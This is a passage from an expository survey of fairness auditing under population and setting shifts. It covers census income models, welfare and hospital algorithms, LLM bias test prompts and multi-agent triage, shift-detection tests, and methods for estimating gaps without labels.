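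Applying a model to a later year changed its results less than applying it to another place. A national model trained on 2014 data lost a little accuracy by 2018, while its demographic parity gap barely changed, with or without an adjustment. The fixed $50,000 cutoff may explain this. As wages rise, more people with the same job and education earn over that amount, so a fixed model makes more mistakes while predicting high incomes at the same rates as before. Four years is also a short test compared with the decade over which the surgical models' gaps between women and men widened.

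Newer and larger datasets did not bring fairer results. In the 1994 data, a model's true positive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher for White people than for Black people. In the 2018 data, with 32 times as many records and a newly trained model, the difference was 14.8 points. The two differences aren't directly comparable, because the $50,000 threshold marked a top-quarter income in 1994, while about 37 percent of the people in the 2018 data earned more than that.

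### Public services in the Global South

These census tests cover only the United States. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a review of the field, found that fairness research as a whole concentrates overwhelmingly on North America and Europe.

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for independent audits and assessments of systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than 20 published in ten years, and only 10 to 15 by their strictest definition. Latin American governments have at least 234 known algorithms. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Three academic audits of commercial face and speech services in India all found much worse performance on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks.

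The count may miss audits that are hard to find, and it excludes unpublished ones. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also have a stake in the subject, since they write for Eticas, which conducts such audits, and they urge funders to require more of them. Much of their evidence comes from Eticas's own work, including two audits whose reports haven't been released, so outsiders can't check those findings.

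One of the unreleased audits, from 2019 and 2020, examined a child-welfare model in an unnamed Latin American country. The model uses 280 variables to score 3.9 million children every month, and local offices in pilot areas receive alerts for the highest-scoring 5 percent. It scores children aged 16 and 17 and children with no information about their parents, although its developers left both groups out of the training and test data.

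Reweighting the test results cannot show how well the model works for these children, because the test data include nobody like them. The results by age could also easily mislead readers about 17-year-olds. The audit found that predicted risk was highest in the 14-to-17 age band, but if the test data excluded the two oldest years as described, that finding is based only on children aged 14 and 15.

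Foreign children are probably underrepresented in the records because many lack a national identity number. The model rated children with national citizenship as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. This gap could reflect a real difference in risk or less information about the foreign children, and an audit of the same records can't distinguish the two.

The label made this harder still, because the model predicts whether a child will enter a programme that separates children from their families, and many children suffer serious harm without entering it. The developers chose this outcome because it was the easiest to predict. Even for this outcome, the model's AUROC of 0.94 gives too favourable an impression. Of 100,000 children, about 300 would enter the programme. The model would flag 5,000 children, including about 219 of those 300 (73 percent), so only about 4 percent of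 its alerts would be correct.

Eticas audited Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient is deteriorating. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its alerts were correct for 68 percent of men and 39 percent of women, and it missed a larger share of the women who died than of the men. The audit used 2,874 records from one hospital, but the system had run in 40 hospitals and clinics. Doctors at each hospital help set the alert thresholds, so the gap between men and women could be quite different at the other sites. Even the results for the audited hospital are uncertain, because few patients that young die in hospital.

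### Test prompts for language models

Developers train language models on enormous mixtures of text and seldom publish a full list of the sources, so an auditor can't compare the training population with the people a model will serve. Auditors usually write test prompts instead. They might give a model the same medical case twice, changing only the patient's race, to see whether its advice differs.

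The mismatch is then between the test prompts and people's actual requests. Suppose an assistant treats two groups equally in hiring decisions, but chooses the cheaper flight 10 percentage points more often for one of them. An audit with only hiring prompts finds no gap. If 40 percent of the assistant's real decisions concern flights and the rest concern hiring, the average gap is 4 percentage points. The same arithmetic applies to a hospital that uses an imaging device missing from the audit.

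Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, searched for bias outside the settings that audits and laws usually cover. They had GPT-5.4 turn activities from a US time-use survey into everyday decisions, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The model then played 20 invented people from each group being compared and chose for each of them. Its choices differed significantly by race, gender or political ideology in 506 decisions, which covered all 17 areas of daily life in the survey.

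Alexander and colleagues warn that their results don't show how common such bias is, because they rewrote scenarios that showed no difference and tried again. They tested 804 combinations of activity and trait and found differences in 506. Even if every combination had taken the maximum of four attempts, tests at the 5 percent level would have produced only about 150 differences by chance, so most of the 506 are probably real. Their implications for users are less clear, because a model that stereotypes a character it is playing may not treat a user from the same group the same way.

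Across unrelated scenarios, the model also chose formal channels such as apps and official forms less often when it played Native American and Pacific Islander characters (40 percent of the time) than when it played White, Black and Asian characters (57 percent). A test limited to job applications would probably not reveal this difference.

When a test changes only the group label in a case, differences in prevalence or severity can't explain a gap in the results, as they could in an audit of patient records. But the test also removes any real differences in how people write about each group. Suppose a model gives lower priority to patients with short notes, and staff write shorter notes about group B. Changing the label would reveal no gap, even though patients in group B would wait longer.

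### Teams of models in emergency triage

In some medical systems, several language models discuss a case before deciding. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether a fairness result for one model holds for a team of models. They took 120 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, the Boston records also used to train the intensive care model, and gave five language models versions of each case that differed only in the patient's stated race. The models rated urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

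Each model first answered alone. The table shows how often changing the patient from White to Black altered the rating, and in which direction.

| Model | Ratings that changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

The percentages come from 1,440 comparisons per model, but these are repeated readings of the same 120 patients. Accuracy was almost the same for the Black and White versions, so an audit that compared only errors by race would have missed the effect.

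Wang and colleagues then formed teams of five agents, all running the same model. The agents answered separately and exchanged views in two rounds, and a final step combined their decisions. In one of the four arrangements, every agent read all the others' answers. The other arrangements linked the agents in a ring, in a chain or through a central hub.

All 20 combinations of model and arrangement rated the Black version as more urgent on average. The largest gap was 0.069 levels, equivalent to moving about 7 in 100 patients up one level. The bias therefore had the same direction in the team as in the single model every time, although the 20 results are not independent because they share the same patients.

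The evidence that teamwork makes the bias worse is weaker. Wang and colleagues stress that every model had at least one arrangement in which the team's gap was at least as large as the single model's. That was true of 13 of the 20 combinations of model and arrangement. If each combination had an even chance, about ten would show this result, and all five models would have at least one such arrangement about 70 percent of the time. It is safer to conclude that discussion didn't remove the bias, and that the single model's result didn't predict how large the team's gap would be.

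Adding a fairness instruction to the final step, or hiding the patient's race from it, did not close the gap either. By then, the earlier agents' urgency ratings already reflected race. Wang and colleagues also tested a team whose agents each received a different version of the patient. They report that this reduced the disparity by 67 to 94 percent when every agent read all the others' output, but that reduction compares two different measures. For ordinary teams, the disparity is the gap between final decisions about two versions of a patient. The mixed team makes only one decision per patient, so its disparity is the gap between agents within one discussion.

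Moving from one model to a team is a different problem from population shift, because here the decision process changed while the patients stayed the same. Chen and colleagues' proof that a gap can't change unless the population does applies only to a fixed model. Reweighting the patients in the original audit can't correct for a change in the decision process, so the auditor has to test the whole team. A hospital outside Boston would have to allow for both changes, since its patients and their notes would also differ.

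## Finding out what differs between two data sources

A fairness gap can change because patients at a new site are older, because they have different illnesses, or because staff photograph them differently, and each calls for a different response. An auditor with labelled records from both sites can test for each of these differences. Schrouff and colleagues designed tests of whether real data meet their three conditions for a fairness result to carry over.

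### Testing one variable at a time

The auditor begins by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For skin disease, Schrouff and colleagues drew arrows from age and sex to the disease and the photograph, and from the disease to the photograph. They then added the site as a variable. An arrow from the site to the disease would mean that patients of the same age and sex tend to have different diseases at the two sites. The auditor then tests for arrows of this kind.

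Age and sex have no causes in the graph, so the auditor compares them directly. Disease needs an adjustment, because a site with older patients will see more of some diseases even if age has the same effect everywhere. The auditor gives each patient a weight

$$w_s(v)\propto\frac{1}{P(V=v\mid S=s)}$$

where *V* stands for the causes of the variable under test and *s* for the site. Patients of a kind that is rare at their site count for more, so the causes have the same distribution at both sites after weighting. If the weighted average of the variable still differs, the site probably affects it directly.

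Suppose 80 percent of patients at one site are young and 20 percent are old, while a second site has 40 percent young and 60 percent old. At both sites, 10 percent of young patients and 30 percent of old patients have eczema. Eczema then makes up 14 percent of cases at the first site and 22 percent at the second. Weighting the two age groups equally makes both figures 20 percent, so age explains the whole difference. If 40 percent of old patients at the second site had eczema, its weighted figure would be 25 percent, and the remaining 5-point difference between the sites would need another explanation.

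Real patients differ in too many ways to count each kind, so the auditor trains a classifier to predict a record's site from the causes and calculates the weights from its predictions. The auditor then uses a t-test on separate records to compare the weighted averages, and repeats the procedure on resampled data to get a stable p-value. Schrouff and colleagues recommend using most of the records to train the classifier. They also capped the weights at 10, a figure they call arbitrary, because extreme weights made the results too noisy.

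A photograph has too many pixels to test each one, so the team summarised each photograph by the outputs of a model trained to recognise the diseases. The test can't detect differences that those outputs don't reflect, or differences that leave their average values unchanged.

To check for false alarms, the team compared the US skin data with itself, using 10,000 cases to calculate the weights and 1,000 for the test. Depending on the condition, between 2 and 8.5 percent of results were significant, compared with an ideal of 5 percent. The team then removed cases so that acne patients were about ten years older on average. The tests correctly found changes in age and acne and none in the photographs, which is encouraging, although real shifts are seldom so simple.

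### Skin patients in the US and Colombia

The first case study used a model that suggests three likely diagnoses from photographs, age and sex. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 12,024 cases from a US telemedicine service and tested it on other US cases and on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The table shows how often the right diagnosis was among the three.

| Age | US | US cases | Colombia | Colombian cases |
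|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 88.5% | 563 | 81.9% | 314 |
| 30 to 44 | 88.4% | 548 | 80.2% | 340 |
| 45 to 64 | 88.9% | 619 | 74.7% | 419 |
| 65 to 89 | 87.8% | 194 | 69.0% | 226 |

The gap between the best and worst age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 points. The paper's margins of error cover only differences between ten retrainings of the model. With so few patients, chance could move the Colombian gap by about 7 points either way, but the steady decline with age still makes a real gap likely.

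The tests found that Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the US. Three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency after adjustment for age and sex. The photographs also differed, even after adjustment for diagnosis. Among older women with seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia, though this comparison includes only 61 US cases and 18 Colombian ones. So none of the three conditions for carrying over a fairness result held.

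These tests show which variables changed, but not how much each change contributed to the gap. Changes in how common each disease is can't fully explain the gap. In Colombia, the model recognised seborrheic keratosis more often in older patients than in younger ones, a pattern absent from the US data, although the numbers were again small.

In a second test, on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, the age gap was 21 points and 25 of the 27 categories differed in frequency. Part of the increase from 3 to 25 probably comes from having nearly 12 times as many cases, so the number of significant results is a poor measure of how much two sites differ.

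Biopsies confirmed some of the Australian diagnoses, while the US labels were clinicians' opinions. Schrouff and colleagues note that their tests can't distinguish a difference in disease from a difference in label quality. Someone who knows how each clinic made its diagnoses has to supply that information.

The team also trained a model on the US and Australian cases together. This brought overall accuracy in Colombia closer to accuracy on the training sites, but the Colombian age gap was still 11.4 points. Without the Australian data, the gap was 11.5 points for the model's single best guess, which is the measure in the accompanying chart. If the 11.4 figure uses the same measure, the added cases barely changed the gap.

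### General and cardiac intensive care

The other case study used data from one Boston hospital. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 17,641 patients from general intensive care units to predict stays of more than three days, then applied it to 10,442 patients from cardiac units.

| Age | Accuracy, general units | Accuracy, cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| 30 to 44 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
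| 45 to 64 | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| 65 to 89 | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| All | 78.6% | 79.7% |

The largest age gap hardly changed, from 7.4 to 7.0 points, and the model was least accurate for the oldest patients in both the general and cardiac units. But for patients aged 45 to 64, the model was much less accurate than for younger adults in the general units and nearly as accurate in the cardiac units. An auditor who tracked only the largest gap would have missed this change. The gap between men and women grew from about 1 point to 2.7 points.

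Several parts of the data had also changed here. Cardiac patients were older, were more often male, and had different medical histories and treatments. The tests found no direct effect of the unit on laboratory results and vital signs (p = 0.45) or on length of stay (p = 0.18), but these results are weak evidence that nothing changed. A classifier could tell the two kinds of unit apart 87 percent of the time from the patients' characteristics, histories and treatments, so many patients had few close counterparts in the other kind of unit. The records also did not include the reason for admission, which probably influenced everything else.

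### Why the remedies failed

Many remedies assume that only one thing has changed. If only the frequency of diseases changes, a developer can reweight the training data to match the new frequencies. If only the recorded features change, the developer can match their distribution. Neither assumption is true when both change.

Another remedy is to use only inputs whose relationships stay the same across sites, but in the intensive care study this would have left the model with no inputs.

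Schrouff and colleagues also adjusted the intensive care model to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. The adjusted model passed the audit there, and its accuracy gap fell from about 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, it was less fair than the original model. The accuracy gap rose from 7 to 11.4 points, and the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16. The adjustment had compensated for a pattern of errors that the cardiac units didn't share, much as the fairness thresholds for one US state created gaps in others.

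The tests are therefore better at finding problems than at showing that a site is safe. They depend on the graph and can't detect a change in anything the records omit. They also need a large labelled sample. The team used 5,000 patients from each kind of unit to calculate the weights for medical history, and found that false alarm rates became more erratic with smaller samples. A clinic with a few hundred labelled cases could detect only large differences.

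### From a list of differences to a cause

A newer method looks for the differences that reduce accuracy. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, introduce SHIFT, which needs labelled data from both sites but no detailed causal graph. It splits the change in average error into two parts:

$$E_1[\ell]-E_0[\ell]=\big(E_1[Z_0]-E_0[Z_0]\big)+E_1[Z_1-Z_0]$$

Here ℓ is the error, and $Z_d(x)$ is the average error among people with features *x* at site *d*, where 0 is the original site and 1 is the new one. The part in brackets comes from having different people at the new site, and the rest comes from different outcomes among people with the same features.

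The auditor chooses a minimum subgroup size and a tolerable loss of accuracy. SHIFT searches part of the data for a subgroup of at least that size whose loss exceeds the limit, then uses the rest to test whether the loss is real. If it is, SHIFT looks for a few variables that could explain it.

Singh and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts hospital readmissions, using 7,468 patients from an academic hospital and 6,515 from a hospital serving mostly disadvantaged patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 42 percent of the new hospital's patients. The most likely cause was the number of emergency visits, which the team found the two hospitals had extracted from their records in different ways. After the team corrected this, the drop attributed to differences between the patients was no longer significant. Retraining the model or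 adjusting its thresholds might have hidden the error.

SHIFT lists a variable as a possible explanation whenever the data can't rule it out, so the list tends to get longer as the sample gets smaller. Even with 8,000 simulated records from each site, the method detected a harmed subgroup in only 56 percent of trials when outcomes had changed, compared with 94 percent when the mix of people had changed. The subgroups also needn't correspond to race, sex or age, so the auditor still has to check who is in them.

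Dividing a change among several causes is harder when the causes interact. Suppose a new scanner alone would lower accuracy by 4 points and a new mix of patients alone by 2, but both together would lower it by 10. The scanner accounts for 4 points if it changes first and 8 if it changes last. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every possible order. Here, they would assign 6 points to the scanner and 4 to the patient mix. The method requires a causal graph and, like the tests of Schrouff and colleagues, relies on classifiers to estimate the weights.

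### Why the best possible model can perform unequally

Similar reasoning applies to two groups at the same site. Pfohl and colleagues use it to explain why a gap between the groups can remain even with perfect data and the best possible model.

Suppose half the people in each of two groups have a disease. Based on a hospital's records, each person's risk is either 10 or 90 percent in group A, and either 40 or 60 percent in group B. The best possible model reports these risks exactly and flags everyone above 50 percent. It classifies 90 percent of people correctly in A and 60 percent in B, and its true positive rates are also 90 and 60 percent. No model could predict better for group B from the same records. The hospital could still be at fault if it had collected less useful information about group B, and a better test might close the gap.

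Whether a measure stays equal depends on how the groups differ. The table shows what Pfohl and colleagues could guarantee for the best possible model, with and without group membership as an input. "No" means equality isn't guaranteed, though it may happen by chance.

| What differs between groups | A score means the same risk: without group | With group | Equalized odds: without group | With group |
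|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of recorded features | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The risk for people with the same features | No | Yes | No | No |
| Only the prevalence of the outcome | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the outcome shows in the features | No | Yes | No | No |
| A combination of these | No | Yes | No | No |

A model is guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds only when the groups differ only in prevalence and the model ignores group membership. If the model uses group membership, it can assign higher risks to people in the group with more disease. This improves its predictions, but its error rates may differ between groups. An auditor who insists on equalized odds may therefore reject the more accurate model.

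### A weighted comparison

In the earlier example of mild and severe disease, case mix explained the whole gap under Pfohl and colleagues' weighted evaluation, but it often explains only part of a gap. Suppose a model makes these predictions for 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple histories, correct | 585 of 650 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Complex histories, correct | 105 of 150 (70%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
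| All patients, correct | 690 of 800 (86.25%) | 135 of 200 (67.5%) |

The gap is 18.75 points. The auditor again reweights the whole population to resemble group B. Each patient's weight is the share of patients with the same kind of history who belong to B. That is 50/700, or 1/14, for simple histories and 150/300, or 1/2, for complex ones, so a patient with a complex history counts seven times as much. The model is right about 90 percent of all simple cases and 65 percent of all complex ones, so the weighted accuracy is

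$$\frac{700\times1\times0.90+300\times7\times0.65}{700\times1+300\times7}=71.25\%$$

Group B's actual accuracy is 3.75 points lower, so case mix doesn't explain everything. A confidence interval would show whether chance could account for the remainder.

This figure understates the difference between the groups, because the whole population includes group B, which supplies half of the complex cases. If group A had group B's case mix, its accuracy would be 75 percent. By that comparison, case mix explains 11.25 points of the gap and leaves 7.5 unexplained.

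The answer also depends on which group the auditor reweights. If group B had A's case mix, its accuracy would be 84.4 percent, leaving a gap of only 1.9 points. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) shows that this choice can reverse a study's conclusion. An auditor concerned about group B's current patients should use B's case mix and say so before calculating the result.

Weights of this kind always lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the extreme values that Schrouff and colleagues had to cap. But when the features almost reveal a person's group, the weighted population consists mainly of group B itself, and comparing the group with itself shows no difference however badly the model treats it. This could easily happen with chest X-rays, from which neural networks can identify a patient's race.

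A poor model can also produce differences between groups. In census data from California, Pfohl and colleagues found only minor miscalibration in income predictions, but the same score corresponded to a different chance of a high income for one small group than for everyone else. This group, which combined Native American and Pacific Islander people, made up less than 1 percent of the records. Adding group membership as an input didn't reduce the difference, but training a separate model for the group did. The general model may have had too few examples from the group.

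The method needs outcomes, group membership and enough people of each kind. The simulations used 20,000 test records, more than many sites have. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) gives a rule for smaller groups, which is to treat a finding of no difference as inconclusive if the comparison had less than an 80 percent chance of detecting a meaningful gap. The system it audits helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance, and the audit adjusts error rates for the medical guidelines involved because some produce more errors than others.

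### When selection defeats the comparison

All these calculations describe only the people in the records. If a person's outcome affects whether they appear in the records, a model can pass every check and still be wrong about the full population.

In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data retained 80 percent of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50 percent of those with it in one group and 25 percent in the other. Among people with a recorded risk of 20 percent, correcting for the missing people would give a true risk of 29 percent in the first group and 44 percent in the second. A model that gave these people a score of 20 percent in both groups would look perfectly calibrated in the audit, and weighting people by their scores would show no difference between the groups.

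Some forms of selection do less damage than others. If inclusion depends only on recorded features and group membership, the best possible model that uses both stays calibrated in the full population. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the risk figures are wrong, but for people with the same score they are wrong by the same amount in every group. Selection does the most damage when inclusion depends on the outcome together with group membership or other features. Kallus and Zhou's residual unfairness arises from a related problem, in which past decisions determine whose outcomes an auditor can see.

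Unrecorded patients can still mislead a comparison of two hospitals. If both hospitals fail to record the same kind of patient, the tests of Schrouff and colleagues may find no difference. If only one does, the missing patients can look like a difference in disease between the hospitals.

### Detecting under-representation from outside

A journalist or regulator may have no access to a model's training data. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) presents a test for whether a group was under-represented in that data, using only the model's answers to queries. The test relies on overfitting, the tendency of models to be more accurate on cases similar to their training data.

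The auditor trains a "shadow" model on a balanced sample, using the same algorithm as the vendor, and then uses a simple classifier to tell the two models apart by their accuracy on batches of queries. If the vendor trained mostly on men, its model should do relatively well on men and badly on women, so the classifier's success will differ between the sexes. To measure how large a difference chance can produce, the auditor repeats the experiment with pairs of models that were both trained on balanced data. A difference larger than 90 percent of those found in the repeated experiments counts as evidence of under-representation, which sets the false alarm rate at 10 percent.

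The table shows how often the test detected under-representation in two tasks. One was predicting income, where the training data had too few women, and the other was predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where it had too few Asian patients. The simple check flags a model if its accuracy is unusually low for the under-represented group.

| Larger group's share of training data | Income: new test | Income: simple check | Warfarin: new test | Warfarin: simple check |
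|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 0% | 82% | 63% |
| 80% | 41% | 0% | 38% | 17% |
| 70% | 24% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| 60% | 15% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The simple check failed on income because women's incomes were easier to predict. Even when 90 percent of the training data came from men, the model predicted income correctly for 79.8 percent of women and 78.5 percent of men. The new test did much better, but it worked well only when a group was almost absent. With a 60 to 40 split, it detected the imbalance little more often than the 10 percent expected by chance. On one set of face images, it detected the complete absence of non-White faces 64 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the simple check.

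A positive result is less conclusive than these rates suggest. Suppose 10 of 100 commercial models were trained on data with a 90 to 10 split and the rest on balanced data. With a detection rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent, the test would flag 8 of the 10 and 9 of the other 90, so more than half of its positive results would be false.

The auditor also needs more than "black-box" suggests. Juarez and colleagues assume the auditor knows the vendor's algorithm and its settings, and has a large labelled sample from the population the model should represent. They split their data into five parts, each with 44,000 people for the income task and 600 for warfarin. They also assume that the training data differs from this population only in the size of each group. The test raised few false alarms in one experiment where the images differed in another way, but that experiment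 doesn't cover every kind of shift.

*Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stronger test that compares the probabilities a model gives instead of its accuracy. On census data, the test distinguished models trained on data that was 50 percent women from models trained on data that was 20 percent women about 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its success varied widely when the auditor didn't know the type of model. Suri and colleagues also found that developers can often hide the make-up of their data by resampling it before training.

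Evidence of under-representation doesn't establish that a fairness gap exists, though it may explain one. To measure the gap by querying the model, an auditor needs data that resembles the people the model serves. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée et al., 2025) proves that the error in a fairness estimate can grow in proportion to the distance between the population in the queries and the one the model serves. In the paper's example, a model trained to predict incomes in California had a demographic parity gap between the sexes of only 0.01 in that state. An auditor who queried it with people from Nebraska, Utah and four other states would have reached the wrong conclusion about its fairness in California.

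## Estimating or bounding a gap without labels from the new population

The tests in the previous section need outcomes from both sites, but a hospital that has just bought a model may have only its patients' records. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that expert labels for medical images are expensive, so a hospital adopting a model most likely has none. An employer choosing a screening tool for a new job may not even have applications yet.

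If the hospital's records include group membership, it can measure the demographic parity gap without outcomes by running the model on its own patients and comparing selection rates between groups. Gaps in accuracy, true positive rate or precision depend on outcomes, so an auditor has to estimate them using outcomes from the audit population and assume that something about those outcomes stays the same in the new population.

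### Importance weighting

One possible assumption is covariate shift, under which people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome at both sites. The auditor returns to the audited people, whose outcomes are known, and counts each one according to how common such people are at the new site. For a person in group *g* with features *x*, the weight is

$$w_g(x)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(X=x\mid G=g)}{P_{\text{audit}}(X=x\mid G=g)}$$

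The weighted average of any measure *M*, such as whether the model was right about a person, then estimates that measure at the new site:

$$E_{\text{new}}[M\mid G=g]=E_{\text{audit}}[w_g(X)\,M\mid G=g]$$

To estimate the true positive rate, the auditor divides the total weight of the ill people whom the model flagged by the total weight of all the ill people.

Suppose an audit covers 1,000 patients in each of two groups, with the same mix of ages in both.

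| | Under 65 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of audited patients | 80% | 20% |
| Share of patients at the new hospital | 40% | 60% |
| Weight | 0.5 | 3 |
| Model correct, group A | 90% | 80% |
| Model correct, group B | 90% | 60% |

In the audit, the model is right for 88 percent of group A and 84 percent of group B. With the weights, the figures are 84 and 72 percent, so the estimated gap at the new hospital is 12 points instead of 4.

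With real records, the auditor can get the weights from a classifier that predicts each record's site, as Schrouff and colleagues did. Each record's weight is the odds that it comes from the new site. If the two samples are the same size, a record with an 80 percent chance of coming from the new site gets a weight of 4. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) uses such weights to evaluate a model on a population without labels.

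Weighting the audit data on a few convenient features can give a wrong estimate of the gap. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) warns that covariate shift may hold for the full records but fail once some features are dropped. For example, if older patients at the new hospital are sicker than those in the audit, weights based on age alone do not account for the difference.

### When a few people carry most of the weight

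Weighting can't help with kinds of people who are missing from the audit, as in the lending example, and an estimate that depends on only a few of them is unreliable. A common rule of thumb converts a weighted sample into the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the 1,000 patients in each group have an effective sample size of about 500 after weighting. If only 20 of the 1,000 had been 65 or over, each of them would have a weight of 30, and together they would carry 60 percent of the total weight. The effective sample size would then be about 55.

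An auditor can reduce the variance by pulling the weights towards 1. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) applies this trade-off to fairness evaluation. Moving every weight halfway to 1 would raise the effective sample from 55 to about 190, but the result would describe a hospital where 31 percent of patients are 65 or over, instead of the actual 60 percent.

Another remedy adds a second model that predicts the first model's error for each kind of person. The auditor averages those predictions over the new site's records, then corrects the average with the weighted audit data. Statisticians call this estimate "doubly robust" because it can still be right if either the weights or the predicted errors are wrong, but not both. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) found such an estimator less sensitive to a badly specified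 model than weighting alone.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extended the method to data in which some outcomes are also missing at the original site. They trained models at one US hospital in the eICU database to predict four abnormal results, such as a raised marker of heart failure, from patients' demographics and details of their admission. They then estimated the models' error at three hospitals with different mixes of age, race and ethnicity. Because doctors order these tests only for some patients, each audited patient needs two corrections:

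$$\text{error at the new site}=E_{\text{audit}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(X)}{p_{\text{audit}}(X)}\cdot\frac{D}{\pi(X)}\cdot L\right]$$

Here *L* is the model's error for a patient, *D* is 1 if the patient had the test and 0 otherwise, and *π*(*X*) is the chance that a patient with features *X* has the test.

With simulated outcomes, where the true error was known, the doubly robust version was the least biased at all three hospitals. With the real outcomes, plain weighting gave relatively wide intervals. For the heart failure marker, the error measured at the original hospital was well below the doubly robust estimate at two of the three new hospitals. Ulichney and Coston could not check which figure was right, because the untested patients have no recorded results.

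Their study estimates overall error. An audit of gaps would need a separate estimate for each group, from fewer patients. Two of the assumptions also can't be tested directly with the available data. The first is that patients with the same features have the same chance of the outcome at both hospitals. The second is that, among such patients, doctors order the test independently of its result. When Ulichney and Coston broke the first assumption in simulations, every method they compared became more biased as the violation grew.

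### Estimating each group's new prevalence

Asiaee and Aryan assume instead that only prevalence changes within each group. The true and false positive rates then carry over from the audit, and the only unknown is each group's new prevalence. Rearranging the earlier formula for the selection rate gives an estimate of it:

$$\hat p_g=\frac{s_g-\text{FPR}_g}{\text{TPR}_g-\text{FPR}_g}$$

where $s_g$ is the share of the group that the model selects in the new population.

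In the rent assistance example, the audit found a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent in both groups. After the factory closes, the model selects 38 percent of group B. The city estimates the prevalence in group B as (0.38 − 0.10)/0.70, or 40 percent, which is correct. Before anyone has fallen behind on rent, the city can now calculate that precision is 84 percent in group B and 67 percent in group A, and that the model is wrong about 14 percent of group B and 12 percent of group A.

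A second method estimates prevalence from the risk scores. It starts with the audit's prevalence, corrects each person's risk using Bayes' rule, takes the average corrected risk as the new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This works well if the scores were calibrated in the audit. In the paper's experiments, the two methods gave nearly identical results.

The estimate is less precise when the model is weak. With 500 unlabelled households from group B, chance can move the selection rate by about 4 points either way. Dividing by 0.70, the difference between the model's true and false positive rates, gives a margin of about 6 points for prevalence. If the rates differed by only 20 points, the margin would be about 21 points.

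Asiaee and Aryan used the estimated prevalences to correct the risk scores and set new thresholds for each group, aiming to restore demographic parity. These are the results for men and women in the Adult income data.

| New prevalence in the two groups | Gap in selection rates, old thresholds | Gap, new thresholds | Accuracy, old thresholds | Accuracy, new thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 0.149 | 0.004 | 85.5% | 85.0% |
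| 15% and 40% | 0.189 | 0.013 | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| 8% and 45% | 0.216 | 0.006 | – | 80.6% |

In simulated data, the gap fell below 0.05 with about 500 unlabelled people per group.

These results provide little evidence about the value of estimating prevalence, because demographic parity doesn't require it. In the same simulations, choosing thresholds that equalised the selection rates, without correcting the scores, cut the gap from 0.106 to 0.023. The full method reached 0.020, a difference well within the variation between runs. The paper also proves a limit on the error when the auditor estimates the new demographic parity gap from the new prevalences. But putting the first method's prevalence estimate into the formula for the selection rate returns the rate the auditor had already observed.

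The method is more useful for precision and accuracy, which an auditor can't observe without outcomes. In simulations, the precision gap predicted by the formula closely matched the measured gap. The paper describes two other datasets, including a medical survey in which prevalence varied naturally from year to year. However, it gives results only for Adult and the simulations, where the assumption held by design.

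### When the inputs have changed

The estimate treats every change in the selection rate as a change in prevalence. Suppose the city replaces its records system and the new one logs more late payments, so the model now selects 20 percent rather than 10 percent of the group B households that keep up with rent. Prevalence stays at 20 percent and the true positive rate at 80 percent.

| Group B | Estimate | Truth |
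|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 31% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% |
| Precision | 79% | 50% |

Precision has fallen from 67 to 50 percent, but the estimate shows it rising to 79.

The opposite mistake happens in the more realistic version of the factory closure, where the newly struggling households have spotless payment records. The model still selects 24 percent of group B, so the estimated prevalence stays at 20 percent even though the true prevalence is 40 percent. The auditor would report a true positive rate of 80 percent when it is actually 45 percent.

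*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tested methods for estimating prevalence under several kinds of shift. All of them became markedly less accurate when the distribution of features among people with the same outcome changed, including the repeated Bayes correction, which was among the best when only prevalence changed.

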